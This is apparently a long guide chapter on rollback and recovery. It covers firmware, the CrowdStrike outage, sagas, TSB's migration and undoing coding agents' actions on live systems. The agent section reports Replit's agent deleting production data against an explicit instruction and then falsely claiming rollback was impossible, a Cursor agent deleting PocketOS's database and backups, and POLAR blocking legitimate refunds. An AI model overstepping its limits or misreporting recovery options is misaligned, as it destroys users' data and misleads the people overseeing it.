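Makers can block old firmware without destroying the phone. Android Authority's *I’ve been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that a friendlier design would show an error message instead. An installer could do this by comparing the two values before it overwrites anything. Makers can also warn owners in advance, as Google did when it announced that the Android 13 update for the Pixel 6 was permanent.

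### When the rollback cannot reach the device

Sometimes the maker has a good earlier version that the device would accept, but the fault has broken the part that receives updates. The best-known case involved ordinary computers rather than firmware. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon runs inside the core of Windows and loads early in startup, so the file crashed the computer and could crash it again at every restart.

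CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) puts the file's release at 04:09 UTC and its withdrawal at 05:27. Computers that came online after the withdrawal did not receive it. But in those 78 minutes it had crashed an estimated 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

A crashed computer could fetch the corrected file only if it stayed up long enough to connect. Some did so after repeated restarts, as many as 15 for some machines in Microsoft's cloud, according to the company. On the rest, someone had to start the computer in a repair mode and delete the faulty file, which usually required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Microsoft released a tool that made the repair from a USB stick, but someone still had to plug it in. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, ten days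 after the fault, that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

Repairing devices by hand takes far longer than withdrawing the update did. If a firm has 3,000 crashed laptops and each takes 15 minutes to repair, the work takes 750 hours, or nearly four weeks for five technicians.

Some CrowdStrike customers had set their systems to stay one version behind to avoid this kind of trouble. They still received the file, because the setting applied to the Falcon program but not to this type of configuration file. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages. An approver who relies on staged release should ask which kinds of update bypass it.

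Espressif's *If the OTA firmware image is faulty, will the device be bricked?* describes firmware that cannot connect to the maker's servers after a restart, so the device cannot receive a replacement. Automatic rollback to the previous version solves this, but the manufacturer has to enable it in the first firmware it ships, because the option is part of the bootloader and a later over-the-air update cannot switch it on. Whether a device can automatically roll back from version 12 may therefore depend on a choice made for version 1, and the answer may differ between devices from different years.

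### An order for approving a firmware update

An approver can work through these checks in order, starting with the one that matters most if everything else goes wrong:

1. Have the team install a deliberately broken image on one spare device from each hardware generation, then leave it alone. If the device does not return to the old version by itself, the plan has to include repair by hand.
2. Find out what the new firmware must do before the device marks it as successful. It should at least contact the update server and download a file, because a device that can do this can still receive a repair.
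3. Ask for the old image's security value, the value the device will store after the update, and the moment at which the stored value rises. The version numbers do not reveal this.
4. Export the settings while the device still runs the old version. Then test the downgrade on a device that has real settings and has run the new version for a week, using any intermediate versions the maker requires. A device fresh from the factory has almost nothing to convert.
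5. Estimate how many devices might need a visit and how long each would take. Check that staff can get the recovery keys without using any of the devices that may fail.
6. Release to a small group and wait well beyond the trial start, since many faults appear only after the device has marked the update as successful.

If the third check shows that the update will block the old version, the approver has to weigh security against the ability to roll back. The team can often split the update into two releases, one that closes the hole and leaves the stored value at 2, and another a few weeks later that raises it to 3. In the meantime, the new code protects against direct attacks on the hole, but an attacker who can already install firmware on the device could reinstall the old version. That risk is probably acceptable for a camera in a locked building, but harder to accept for a phone, because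 a thief has more time to work on it.

The team could also rebuild the old version with the vulnerability fixed and a security value of 3. Operators could then roll back to it even after the stored value had risen, but the team would have to build and test one more version.

If there is no time for either and attackers are already using the hole, installing the update with no way to roll it back is usually the better choice, because the attacks are certain, while a serious fault in the update is only a possibility. The update should then go first to a group of devices that staff can reach and repair by hand within a day.

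## Handling trades, payments and messages that others have acted on

Rollbacks, restores and repair scripts cannot undo external commitments such as a shop's payment to a supplier, and the shop cannot simply take the money back from the supplier's account. It can compensate for such commitments afterwards, or hold them back for a while and check them before anyone else sees them. Both options require preparation before the release.

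### Why a saved copy cannot call an effect back

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions in a database's all-or-nothing transactions by whether the system can undo them. The system can undo ordinary database changes because it logs the old values. Gray compared this log to the string that Theseus followed back out of the Labyrinth. The system cannot undo what Gray called real actions, such as paying out cash or moving part of an aeroplane's wing.

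Gray's rule was to delay every real action until the transaction commits, which is when the database permanently accepts its changes. When a customer withdraws £50, the bank's database subtracts the £50 and commits before the machine pays out. If the database fails before committing, no cash has left the machine. Each waiting action has a number, so a system that restarts halfway through can discard duplicates and avoid paying twice.

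This protects the bank if the system crashes, but not if a faulty program finishes and pays out the wrong amount. Only another transaction can correct that error, as when an employer who has underpaid someone pays the difference. Bookkeepers have long done the same, leaving a wrong entry in the books and adding another to correct it.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes a related problem in programs that run on several machines and return to a checkpoint after a crash. Suppose a booking program sells seat 14A, prints the ticket, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved a minute earlier. It has no record of the sale and may sell the seat again. If it had only sent a message to another program, that program could also return to an earlier checkpoint, but a printed ticket cannot be withdrawn. So before a system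 sends anything outside, it has to ensure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Researchers call this the output commit problem. The booking program could solve it by saving a checkpoint or a log entry before printing each ticket, which delays every ticket slightly.

The survey covers only programs that stop when they fail. A faulty release usually keeps running, and it can send wrong payments even when the output commit problem is solved, because solving it only ensures that the system can recover the state that produced them. Someone still has to check whether the payments are right, which takes much longer than writing a log entry.

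Restoring internal data can make matters worse. Suppose a company pays 200 suppliers at 9:30, discovers damaged records at noon, and restores its database to 9:00. The database now lists all 200 invoices as unpaid, and the next payment run will pay them again. To prevent this, the company needs a list of sent payments, kept where the restore does not change it, and must use that list to mark the invoices as paid before the next run.

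### A saga that goes wrong

In the 1980s, long transactions were a practical problem because they kept other work waiting for the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones that commit separately. The database then guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. According to Salem (2018), in *Sagas*, an encyclopedia entry, each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ. A saga of n steps runs either as

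T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it stops after step j, as

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Others can see the effects of each step as soon as it commits, which may be long before the saga ends.

Suppose a travel website sells a trip for £900, but a faulty release puts the wrong departure time in the customer's email, 18:00 instead of 08:00. She arrives at the airport in the afternoon, so the last of the five steps fails, and the website starts to compensate for the other four.

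| Step | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: charge the customer's card £900 | C₁: refund £900 | Works; her card statement shows both entries |
| T₂: transfer £300 to a guesthouse | C₂: get the £300 back | Fails; the owner has already withdrawn the money |
| T₃: buy a plane ticket for £400 | C₃: cancel the ticket | Works in part; the airline returns only £60 in taxes after a missed flight |
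| T₄: email the itinerary | C₄: email a correction | Works, but the plane has left |
| T₅: check the customer in | None | Never took place |

The website took in £900, paid out £700, recovered £60 and refunded £900, so it has lost £640. The customer has all her money back, but she has missed the wedding she was flying to.

In the theory set out in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990), compensation guarantees a consistent state, but that state may differ from the one that would have existed if the original transaction had never happened. When a customer returns goods, for example, the shop may already have reordered stock from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. Whether to cancel the supplier order and remove the name depends on the shop's policy. If nobody has stated that policy, the programmer or AI system writing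 the code will have to guess it.

Korth also requires a compensation to finish once it has begun. A database can enforce this on its own records, but the website cannot make the guesthouse comply. Reversing a bank credit can also fail if the account's owner has withdrawn the money, according to Enterprise Integration Patterns, a design guide for connecting business systems. The bank may then overdraw the account or try to collect the debt. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* advises programs to record how far a compensation has progressed, retry the step that failed, and alert a person if only manual work can fix it. Gray had suggested the same last resort in 1981, with the program sending a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

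If the website follows the formula strictly, C₁ has to wait for C₂, and the customer gets no refund until the guesthouse pays. Microsoft says compensations need not run in exact reverse order and can sometimes run in parallel. The website should refund the customer at once and pursue the guesthouse for payment separately.

A saga starts compensating when a step reports a failure or someone cancels. Here the faulty step, T₄, reported success, so no compensation started before the customer missed her flight. A release that pays everyone 10% too much may never trigger a compensation, so staff have to find the affected payments and start the compensations themselves.

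A rollback can also leave running sagas stuck. If version 2 added the guesthouse payment, version 1 has no code for C₂, so it cannot complete or cancel trips that are half-finished when operators roll back. Operators should either stop new bookings and finish the open ones before the rollback, or keep the compensations in a separate program that stays in place. The same applies to compensation software for AI agents.

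Much of the loss comes from the order of the steps. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* puts the steps that the system can compensate for first, then a "pivot", or point of no return, and then steps that the system can repeat until they succeed. Repeating them must be harmless, so an instruction should read "pay invoice 731" rather than "pay £300". The travel website could have reserved the room and the seat without paying, then compared the itinerary with the airline's own timetable. It would have found the wrong departure time before any money moved.

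### Holding effects back

A holding period gives staff time to find a fault before its effects leave the company. Suppose a company creates 10,000 payments an hour, holds each for 30 minutes, and discovers after 45 minutes that a new release calculates them wrongly. By then it has created 7,500 payments. The 2,500 from the first 15 minutes have gone out, but the company can still stop the other 5,000. In general, the only payments that have gone out are those created more than one holding period before the fault is found, so a 45-minute hold would have stopped all 7,500.

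This assumes that the hold does not delay discovery of the fault, but it often does. If the company learns of faults from recipients' complaints, a 30-minute hold also delays the first complaint by 30 minutes. The company then discovers the fault after 75 minutes, when 7,500 payments have gone out, the same number as without a hold. To benefit from the hold, the company has to check the payments while they wait, for instance by recalculating a sample with the old version or comparing the totals with last week's.

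Holding payments also delays the correct ones. Suppose one release in 100 has such a fault, a wrong payment costs £25 to put right, and the company holds payments for the first 24 hours after each release. Over 100 releases, it delays 24 million payments and saves an average of 5,000 × £25, or £125,000, which is about half a penny per delayed payment. If it holds payments for only the first two hours, it saves the same amount but delays 2 million payments, so the saving is about 6 pence for each. A half-hour delay doesn't affect an employee whose wages are due the next morning, but it may cost a house buyer far more than 6 pence if the seller will not hand over the keys until the money arrives. It would therefore make sense to hold wages and exempt house purchases, although the exempt payments would then have no protection.

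The program that holds the payments should not be part of the release. Otherwise a rollback may install an old version that cannot hold payments and sends the whole queue at once, including the 5,000 wrong ones.

Some effects cannot be delayed, and others have faults that appear only after they arrive. In either case, the company can send a small batch first. If it pays 100 people and waits an hour for complaints before paying the rest, a fault that recipients report within the hour affects at most 100 people. This works better for monthly wages than for a continuous flow of payments, where the backlog would grow by 10,000 payments during the wait.

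A cap on the total works even if nobody has noticed the fault. If an average payment is £80 and a normal hour's payments total £800,000, the company might set the cap at £1 million. A fault that multiplies every amount by 100 would reach the cap in 45 seconds, after 125 payments. The cap would not stop a fault that pays the right amounts to the wrong accounts, because the total would stay normal. The cap also has to be able to stop payments. Knight Capital's position limit could not stop orders because it was not connected to the router.

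A sender can label a message as provisional. An online shop could acknowledge an order at once but mark the price as provisional, then confirm it in the evening after someone has checked the day's totals. The customer may still act on the first message, but has less reason to feel cheated if the price changes. Labels are less useful for messages between programs, because the receiving program has to be able to read the label and wait for confirmation.

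Finally, an organisation can arrange the right to cancel in advance. Suppose the travel website can pay £15 more for a room with free cancellation, and otherwise loses £300 on each failed booking. The free cancellation is worth buying if more than 5% of bookings fail. A failure rate that high is unlikely on an ordinary day but quite possible in the first hours after a release. Without such an agreement, somebody else decides whether to cancel. In Knight's case, the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

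### How TSB gave up its way back

Sometimes an organisation's own contracts prevent it from returning to its old system. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but went on using Lloyds' computer systems. In April 2018 it moved to a new platform, which failed while customers were using it, and TSB could not go back to the old one. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), in which the regulator fined TSB, gives most of the dates.

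TSB had a contract to use Lloyds' platform until 2024. It could leave earlier by migrating to another platform, or by a "carve-out", in which a new supplier would run a copy of the Lloyds platform. Outside advisers recommended the carve-out in December 2014. The Spanish bank Sabadell then bought TSB and planned to move it to a British version of its own platform, Proteo. Sabadell had already moved seven banks to Proteo, which was in use and proven in Spain, but the British version did not yet exist.

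In December 2015 TSB's board came to prefer the migration, but kept its right to the carve-out until it had more assurance. According to the minutes, the board could not risk giving up the carve-out and being left without a working system if the migration stalled.

| Date | What TSB did | What it could still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Preferred migration and kept the carve-out | Stay with Lloyds until 2024, carve out or migrate |
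| 10 April 2018 | The board approved the exit notice to Lloyds | Postpone the move, but no longer carve out or stay for long |
| 17 April | Received the final report on performance tests | The same |
| 20 April | Started to transfer the data | Probably still stop, since completion needed a separate approval |
| 22 April | Completed the transfer | Return only in a "very short window" before the Lloyds platform went out of use |

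(The last column is partly an inference from the terms of the contract and the sequence of approvals.)

The regulator concludes that a rollback plan was impossible for TSB in these circumstances, and that returning to the old platform after the migration was essentially impossible. The carve-out was never strictly a rollback plan, because a new supplier would first have had to build and start the copy. It protected TSB if the migration failed before the transfer. TSB's right to the carve-out would have lasted until 31 March 2019, but it lapsed with the exit notice, which the board approved a week before the last test report arrived. Lloyds owned and ran the old platform, so TSB could not have kept it going alone. Even with Lloyds' help, TSB would have had to carry back every payment that customers had made on the new platform.

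The data arrived intact, and TSB (2019) says that it transferred every account "to the penny". But parts of the bank's two data centres, which were supposed to be identical, had different settings. TSB had planned to test both centres working together but tested only one. Its technology staff made that decision informally, without referring it to anyone more senior. When mobile and internet banking failed, customers turned to branches and telephone lines, which could not cope either.

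BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* states that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some of them for several weeks. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, reports that compensation, fraud losses and other expenses cost £330 million. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank*, fines came to a further £48.65 million, and TSB returned to normal operations in December 2018.

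How far TSB should have foreseen this is disputed. A review its board commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May found that the system was "neither stable nor complete" and that its operator, the Sabadell subsidiary Sabis, was not ready to run it, according to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*. The board disagreed with parts of the review. TSB points to nine successful dress rehearsals, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from suppliers. But the rehearsals and the pilot had not shown that both data centres could carry the full number of customers. The regulator also found that some of the assurances were closer to good intentions than to statements of completed work. For example, Sabis expressed confidence in the platform in a letter of 5 April, when some tests were unfinished.

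Moving customers in groups would have left more of them on the old platform when the trouble began. TSB did move some functions early, including cash machines and the mobile app, but transferred most of the data in one weekend. It said that a staged move would have cost more, that Lloyds seemed unwilling, and that customers with products on both platforms could not have seen them all in one place. Computer Weekly quotes IBM's account of helping another bank, which ran several trial migrations, rolled them back and fixed the faults, then launched with programme members, staff and selected customers before anyone else. IBM was describing its own work, and that bank may not have depended on another company's platform as TSB did.

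The Prudential Regulation Authority expected TSB to prepare more thoroughly for incidents because its move was largely irreversible. It did not fault TSB simply for making such a move, but found that TSB had not rehearsed a failure of this size with Sabis and its suppliers. When a team cannot go back, it has to rely on repairing the new system quickly, and it can test its ability to do so beforehand.

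### Finding the point of no return and writing it down

TSB lost its alternatives in stages, the first of them 12 days before the new platform opened. A team can find such dates by listing everything that its way back depends on, along with the moment when each item stops being available. Suppose a company will pay its June wages from a new payroll system:

| What the way back needs | Available until |
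|---|---|
| Two clerks who can run the old system | 12 June, when they move to other jobs |
| June's wages still under the company's control | 25 June at 16:00, when the bank executes the payment file |
| The licence for the old system | 30 June |

Nobody can run the old system after 12 June, so that is the point of no return, even if the project plan schedules the final decision for 25 June. If the company keeps the two clerks for two more weeks and they have a payment file ready, it can choose the old system for June's wages until 16:00 on 25 June. After that it can only compensate for mistakes in June's wages. It can return to the old system for July only if it keeps both the clerks and the licence until it has paid July's wages. Keeping the option open for June costs two weeks' pay for both clerks, and keeping it open for July costs about another month's pay for both and another month's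 licence. The approver can compare these sums with the cost of paying everyone wrongly.

Employees who know only the program will miss some of these dates. The lawyers know when an exit notice takes effect, the finance department knows when the bank stops accepting recalls, and managers know when staff will leave. The approver should ask each of them, and ask the team for every place where the new code sends something outside the company. If nobody has read all the code, it is safer to find those places by running it on a test network that blocks outgoing connections and records each attempt. The test will still miss messages that the program sends only in rare cases.

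Microsoft advises designers to define points of no return clearly and to place irreversible steps after all critical checks. Each point should have a written entry stating the exact time, what becomes impossible afterwards, who may approve going ahead, what evidence they must have seen, and what the team will do if a fault appears later. TSB's entry for 10 April could have read: "Exit notice to Lloyds. No carve-out after this. Requires the final test report, covering both data centres." Anyone checking that entry would have seen that the report was not due for another week. If the contract required notice some time before the move, TSB would have had to finish the tests earlier or choose a later weekend.

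## Undoing what a coding agent has done to live systems

A tool that only suggests code has no effect until a developer accepts the suggestion, but a coding agent runs commands on the developer's computer. It also logs in to databases and cloud services with passwords or access tokens that someone gave it or that it found in a file. It can therefore change live data before anyone has a release to approve.

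### What a checkpoint brings back

Coding tools usually offer checkpoints for undoing an agent's work. When Anthropic added them to Claude Code in September 2025, it said they cover Claude's own edits to files but not the user's edits or changes made by shell commands, and it advised using version control as well. Agents use shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, to delete files, run schema migrations and control cloud servers, so checkpoints leave out much of what can go wrong.

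Take a developer who asks an agent to repair a booking website, dislikes the result and returns to the checkpoint from the start of the session:

| What the agent did | After the return to the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Edited four source files with its editing tool | All four files are back |
| Deleted a folder of images with a shell command | The images are still missing |
| Ran a schema migration on the live database | The database keeps its new structure |
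| Deleted a cloud server that looked unused | The server is still gone |
| Emailed 40 customers about a changed booking | The customers still have the email |

A tool that copied the whole project folder at each checkpoint could also recover the images, but none of the last three items. Returning to a checkpoint may even break a working website, because the restored source files were written for the old database structure.

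Some tools also rewind the conversation. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish an agent's context, the text it works from, from the state of the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some changes to the world. After a rewind, the agent has no record of emailing the 40 customers, so it may email them again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a tool that records irreversible effects and restricts what an agent may retry after a checkpoint is restored.

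### Replit in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026

Replit hosts programs that users build by instructing its agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out the service when the agent deleted data from his production database, even though he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and got his data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible and that the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

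The false statement about rollback could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and spent three days re-entering records, a later restore would have erased that work. An agent can make confident claims about backups without checking them, so its user should ask the hosting company or test a restore on a separate copy.

The same caution applies when an agent reports success. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. Before the system closes a task that the agent reports as finished, a separate program checks new screenshots to confirm that the intended change was made and that records the user wanted left alone are unchanged. In a study with 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery with this system than with a chat interface. Sessions with both interfaces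 replayed the same recorded actions, so the study measured people's perceptions, not whether they recovered more.

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups on its volume with a single call to the hosting company Railway. Published accounts conflict on the exact date and on the recovery. Because the call removed those backups, any recovery had to use a copy that the call could not reach.

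| | The agent's error | Design of permissions | Design of backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted data despite an instruction to change nothing, then gave wrong advice about recovery | An agent doing development work could write to production data | A usable earlier state survived the deletion |
| PocketOS | Deleted a storage volume that held live data | One call with the agent's credential was enough | The backups were on the volume that the agent deleted |

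Both agents made serious errors. Better agents would presumably make fewer, but a company that relies on an agent to avoid such errors needs a very low error rate. If an agent makes one destructive mistake in every 2,000 tasks and does 100 tasks a day, the company should expect one such mistake every 20 days. An agent ten times as reliable would still make one every 200 days. If the agent's credential doesn't allow it to delete the database, it can't make that particular mistake, however often it tries.

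Read-only access prevents an agent from doing some tasks, such as testing a migration on a database. Separating the development and production databases, as Replit set out to do, mostly solves this, because the agent can change the development copy freely while a person applies the finished migration to production.

### Sorting an agent's tools by how far they can be undone

Some actions need more protection than others. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action, based on what it would take to recover if the action succeeded exactly as requested. They applied these classes to 536 tools from 20 collections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format software makers use to describe tools to agents. Some examples below involve Git, the most widely used version-control system, in which a "commit" is a saved set of changes.

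| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 333 | Read rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify the user | 31 | Make a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 | Create a database table |
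| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 | Clear the changes prepared for the next commit |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing is enough | Never act without permission | 115 | Run a command that overwrites database rows |

Overwriting rows is in R4 because the tool examined commits each change before it reports back, and a database's own rollback command can reverse only uncommitted changes. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are in R4. This figure counts tools, not how often agents use them, so it is compatible with the much lower share of irreversible actions that Anthropic found in its usage data.

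MCP already lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive, or able to affect outside systems. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes, the result differed from their rating for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. No combination of MCP labels means "compensable" (R2), so the result differed for every R2 tool in the comparison. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. For 20 of those, an agent following the MCP labels would go ahead without the approval that Waghmare and Sufi's ratings require.

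That does not prove the MCP labels wrong, because the authors' own ratings are drafts prepared with AI assistance. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the draft. He placed 67 tools in a higher class and six in a lower one. He gave 139 of the 148 ratings by approving, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed, so even the matches do not independently confirm the draft.

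The disagreement was greatest over R1, the only class of changes that an agent may make without asking. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft put in R1, but Sufi put only two tools there. The paper attributes the differences partly to whether a reviewer assumes that outsiders might see the change, and to who could carry out the recovery. An approver who sees "restorable" beside a tool therefore needs to ask under which conditions the change can be reversed.

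Asking a person about everything else has a drawback too, because it interrupts the work often. In a replay of 1,209 recorded benchmark runs without attacks, the paper's gate would have paused for approval 1,904 times, including at least once in 651 of the 770 successful runs. People who see so many requests may well start to approve them unread.

### When undoing the agent's work erases someone else's

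Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works in practice. In one trial an agent edited a text file, another person then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

- **Put back the saved file.** This removed the agent's edit and the other person's work.
- **Put it back only if nobody has touched the file since.** The program noticed the later change and left the file alone, so the work survived, but so did the agent's edit.
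- **Merge.** The program compared the saved file, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's edit.

When both changes were on the same line, the merge could not separate them and left the decision to a person. The results were the same for all four test files.

The failure in the Git trial was less obvious. The agent made a commit, a contributor made another, and the researchers then ran a common undo command that steps the branch back by one commit. This removed the contributor's commit from the branch, because it was the latest, and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file remained on disk, so somebody could have committed it again. But an operator who saw the command finish without an error might have assumed that the agent's change was gone.

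In the SQLite trial, the agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a test that checked only for the old state would have passed despite the lost data. An agent's undo, like a repair of damaged records, has to preserve newer work.

An undo can also fail when nothing else has changed the data since. The documented method could not fully reverse a commit made while Git was partway through merging two branches. It restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

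These were small trials on artificial files, chosen to test particular claims. They show that these failures can happen, but not how often. The later change always came after the agent had finished, and no trial covered the harder case, in which somebody writes to the file while the undo is running.

### Systems built to undo an agent's actions

Few researchers have worked on recovery for agents that keep data between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works on such agents and related subjects and found some rollback mechanism in only 27. None reported how often recovery succeeded after data had been corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey does not cover the whole field, but it included a specific search for work on rollback, so it is unlikely to understate how common such work is. *UndoBench* (2026) is an attempt to measure recovery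 separately from ordinary competence, using 36 workflows and 36 faults that interrupt them.

Four designs show the main approaches. The first two compensate after a failure, STRATUS tests a group of changes before keeping them, and POLAR, before the agent acts, looks for a way to undo the action.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga method to groups of agents that plan a task together. The system records how to compensate for each operation and which other operations depend on it. If a flight becomes unavailable, the system uses this record to find the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense. Separate agents check the results, because a language model is poor at finding its own mistakes. Chang and Geng report that the system's plans were more consistent than those of single models, including after disruptions.

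*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to rely less on the language model than SagaLLM, in which the model has to find the compensations and write the code that runs them. The program sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. When a call fails, the program retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes through the log and compensates for everything the agent has done. Developers can state in advance which tool reverses which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If they haven't, the program asks a language model.

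In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, the agent books flights for three people and the third booking always fails, so it should cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two runs out of three and SagaLLM in one. On a task with a permanent machine breakdown, RAC succeeded three times and SagaLLM twice. A difference of one run could easily be chance. Without its usual limits, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning on the breakdown task and took 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions.

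The comparison has other weaknesses. SagaLLM's published code did not run, so Perera and colleagues repaired it, and its developers might have done this differently. The paper is also inconsistent about RAC's results on another task, reporting three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another. A stronger language model did not reliably help RAC, which failed all three runs of the flight task with GPT-5.4.

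**STRATUS.** This system repairs faults in cloud services, where a failed repair can make an outage worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, therefore have the agent work in groups of at most 20 commands and compare the severity of the outage before and after each group:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each part counts. If the severity has not risen, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them in reverse order, using a record of what each command changed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a bad version of a program and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the system returns to the state with severity 15. Severity may rise temporarily within a group. Moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it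 to 9, and the system keeps the changes.

On two sets of test problems, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues prove that severity, when measured between groups of commands, never exceeds its starting value. But the proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. STRATUS can enforce the second condition on its own agents, but apparently not on an engineer who logs in during the outage. The severity formula also has no term for damaged data. If a repair clears three alerts but corrupts 500 invoices without triggering a new alert, severity falls and the system keeps the repair.

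*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a way to reverse a tool call before the agent makes it. People first write down how each tool can be reversed. The program then scores each step of the reversal from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation that loses something scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.8.

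Kang and colleagues tried this with six language models on customer-service tasks in three fields. The average score, which measures task completion and not harm avoided, improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. Four of the six models did better with airline bookings, but most did worse in retail, where the program often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted.

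A further test, with one model on airline bookings, raises doubts about the search. Refusing nearly every change worked about as well as checking what could be reversed. The full method improved the score by 0.080. A version that accepted only exact inverses improved it by 0.087, and it refused nearly every change because no airline tool had an exact inverse.

### When a tool has no known way back

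The four systems differ most in how they handle an action that nobody knows how to undo. RAC assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification but defend it with the example of a print command. Nothing can "unprint" a page, but a program that raised an error at every such command would be unusable. They add that no compensation system can help when a tool has side effects but no compensation.

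Both points are fair, but the assumption groups harmless tools with irreversible ones. Reading a file has no compensation because there is nothing to undo, and sending an email has none because nobody can recall the message. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings give a rough idea of the proportions. They list 333 tools with no effect and 115 that are irreversible, so the assumption would wrongly treat about a quarter of these 448 tools as harmless. It can also fail for a tool that has a compensation if the language model searching for one misses it.

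Say an agent at a wholesaler opens a supplier account, emails the supplier's new bank details to 60 customers, and then fails to schedule a payment. RAC would close the account but do nothing about the email. The operator would see a report that the rollback was complete and have no reason to warn the customers, some of whom may pay into the wrong account.

Other designs start from the opposite assumption:

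| Design | What happens if an action has no known way back |
|---|---|
| RAC | The agent may act, and a later rollback skips the action |
| STRATUS | The system refuses the action or substitutes a recoverable one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it |
| POLAR | The program blocks the call |
| Reversibility Classes | An unrecognised call counts as R4, so the agent has to ask |

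Refusing is safer for live systems but blocks legitimate work, as POLAR's retail results suggest. RAC could keep most of its convenience if it distinguished tools confirmed to be harmless from unchecked ones. Someone would need to confirm only once that printing is harmless. The agent could still use an unchecked tool where the risk is low, but the rollback report should list that action as "not undone". As future work, Perera and colleagues suggest letting the user decide.

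### What to require before the agent starts

An approver should first check what the agent's credentials allow, because an instruction such as "do not touch production" did not stop Replit's agent. The agent should have its own credential for a development copy and, at most, read access to live data. A person or a separate deployment system can then apply its finished changes. The team also has to look for other credentials in the files and settings the agent can read, because a token left in an old script gives the agent all of that token's permissions. The login test for backup deletion also works for the agent's other forbidden actions. The agent's credential should expire when the task ends, and the approver should know who can cancel it sooner.

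As it does before a release, the team needs a recent, tested backup that the agent's credential cannot delete. It should also ask the hosting company what else is lost when a database, a storage volume or a whole project is deleted, and whether the company can recover what was lost and for how long after the deletion.

The record of the agent's actions must also be outside its control, so that neither a mistaken command nor a rewound conversation can remove entries. For each call, it should contain the time, the tool, the exact instruction, the system affected, the old value or the location of a saved copy, and any outside recipients. At 2 kilobytes an entry, a session of 500 calls takes up 1 megabyte. If saving the old value fails, the agent should not make the change.

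Finally, the team should write down a way back for each tool that can change something, including the condition under which it stops being safe. For the tools in the trials above, the entries could be quite short:

| Action | Way back | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Put back the saved copy | Nobody has changed the file since; otherwise merge |
| Make a commit | Remove that commit | It is still the latest, and no merge was in progress |
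| Create a table | Delete the table | It is still empty, and nothing else uses it |
| Overwrite rows | Write back the saved values | Each row still holds the agent's value |
| Send an email | None; send a correction | The list of recipients is complete |

Any tool without an entry should stay switched off or require a person's approval each time. Someone other than the agent should carry out the checks and afterwards confirm that the agent's change is gone and that other people's later work is still there.

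## Keeping merged AI-written code removable

A team may find a fault in AI-written code only after it has merged the code into the program's main version and other developers have built on it. The team can still revert the change with a single command, but later code may depend on what the revert removes.

### How Git computes a revert

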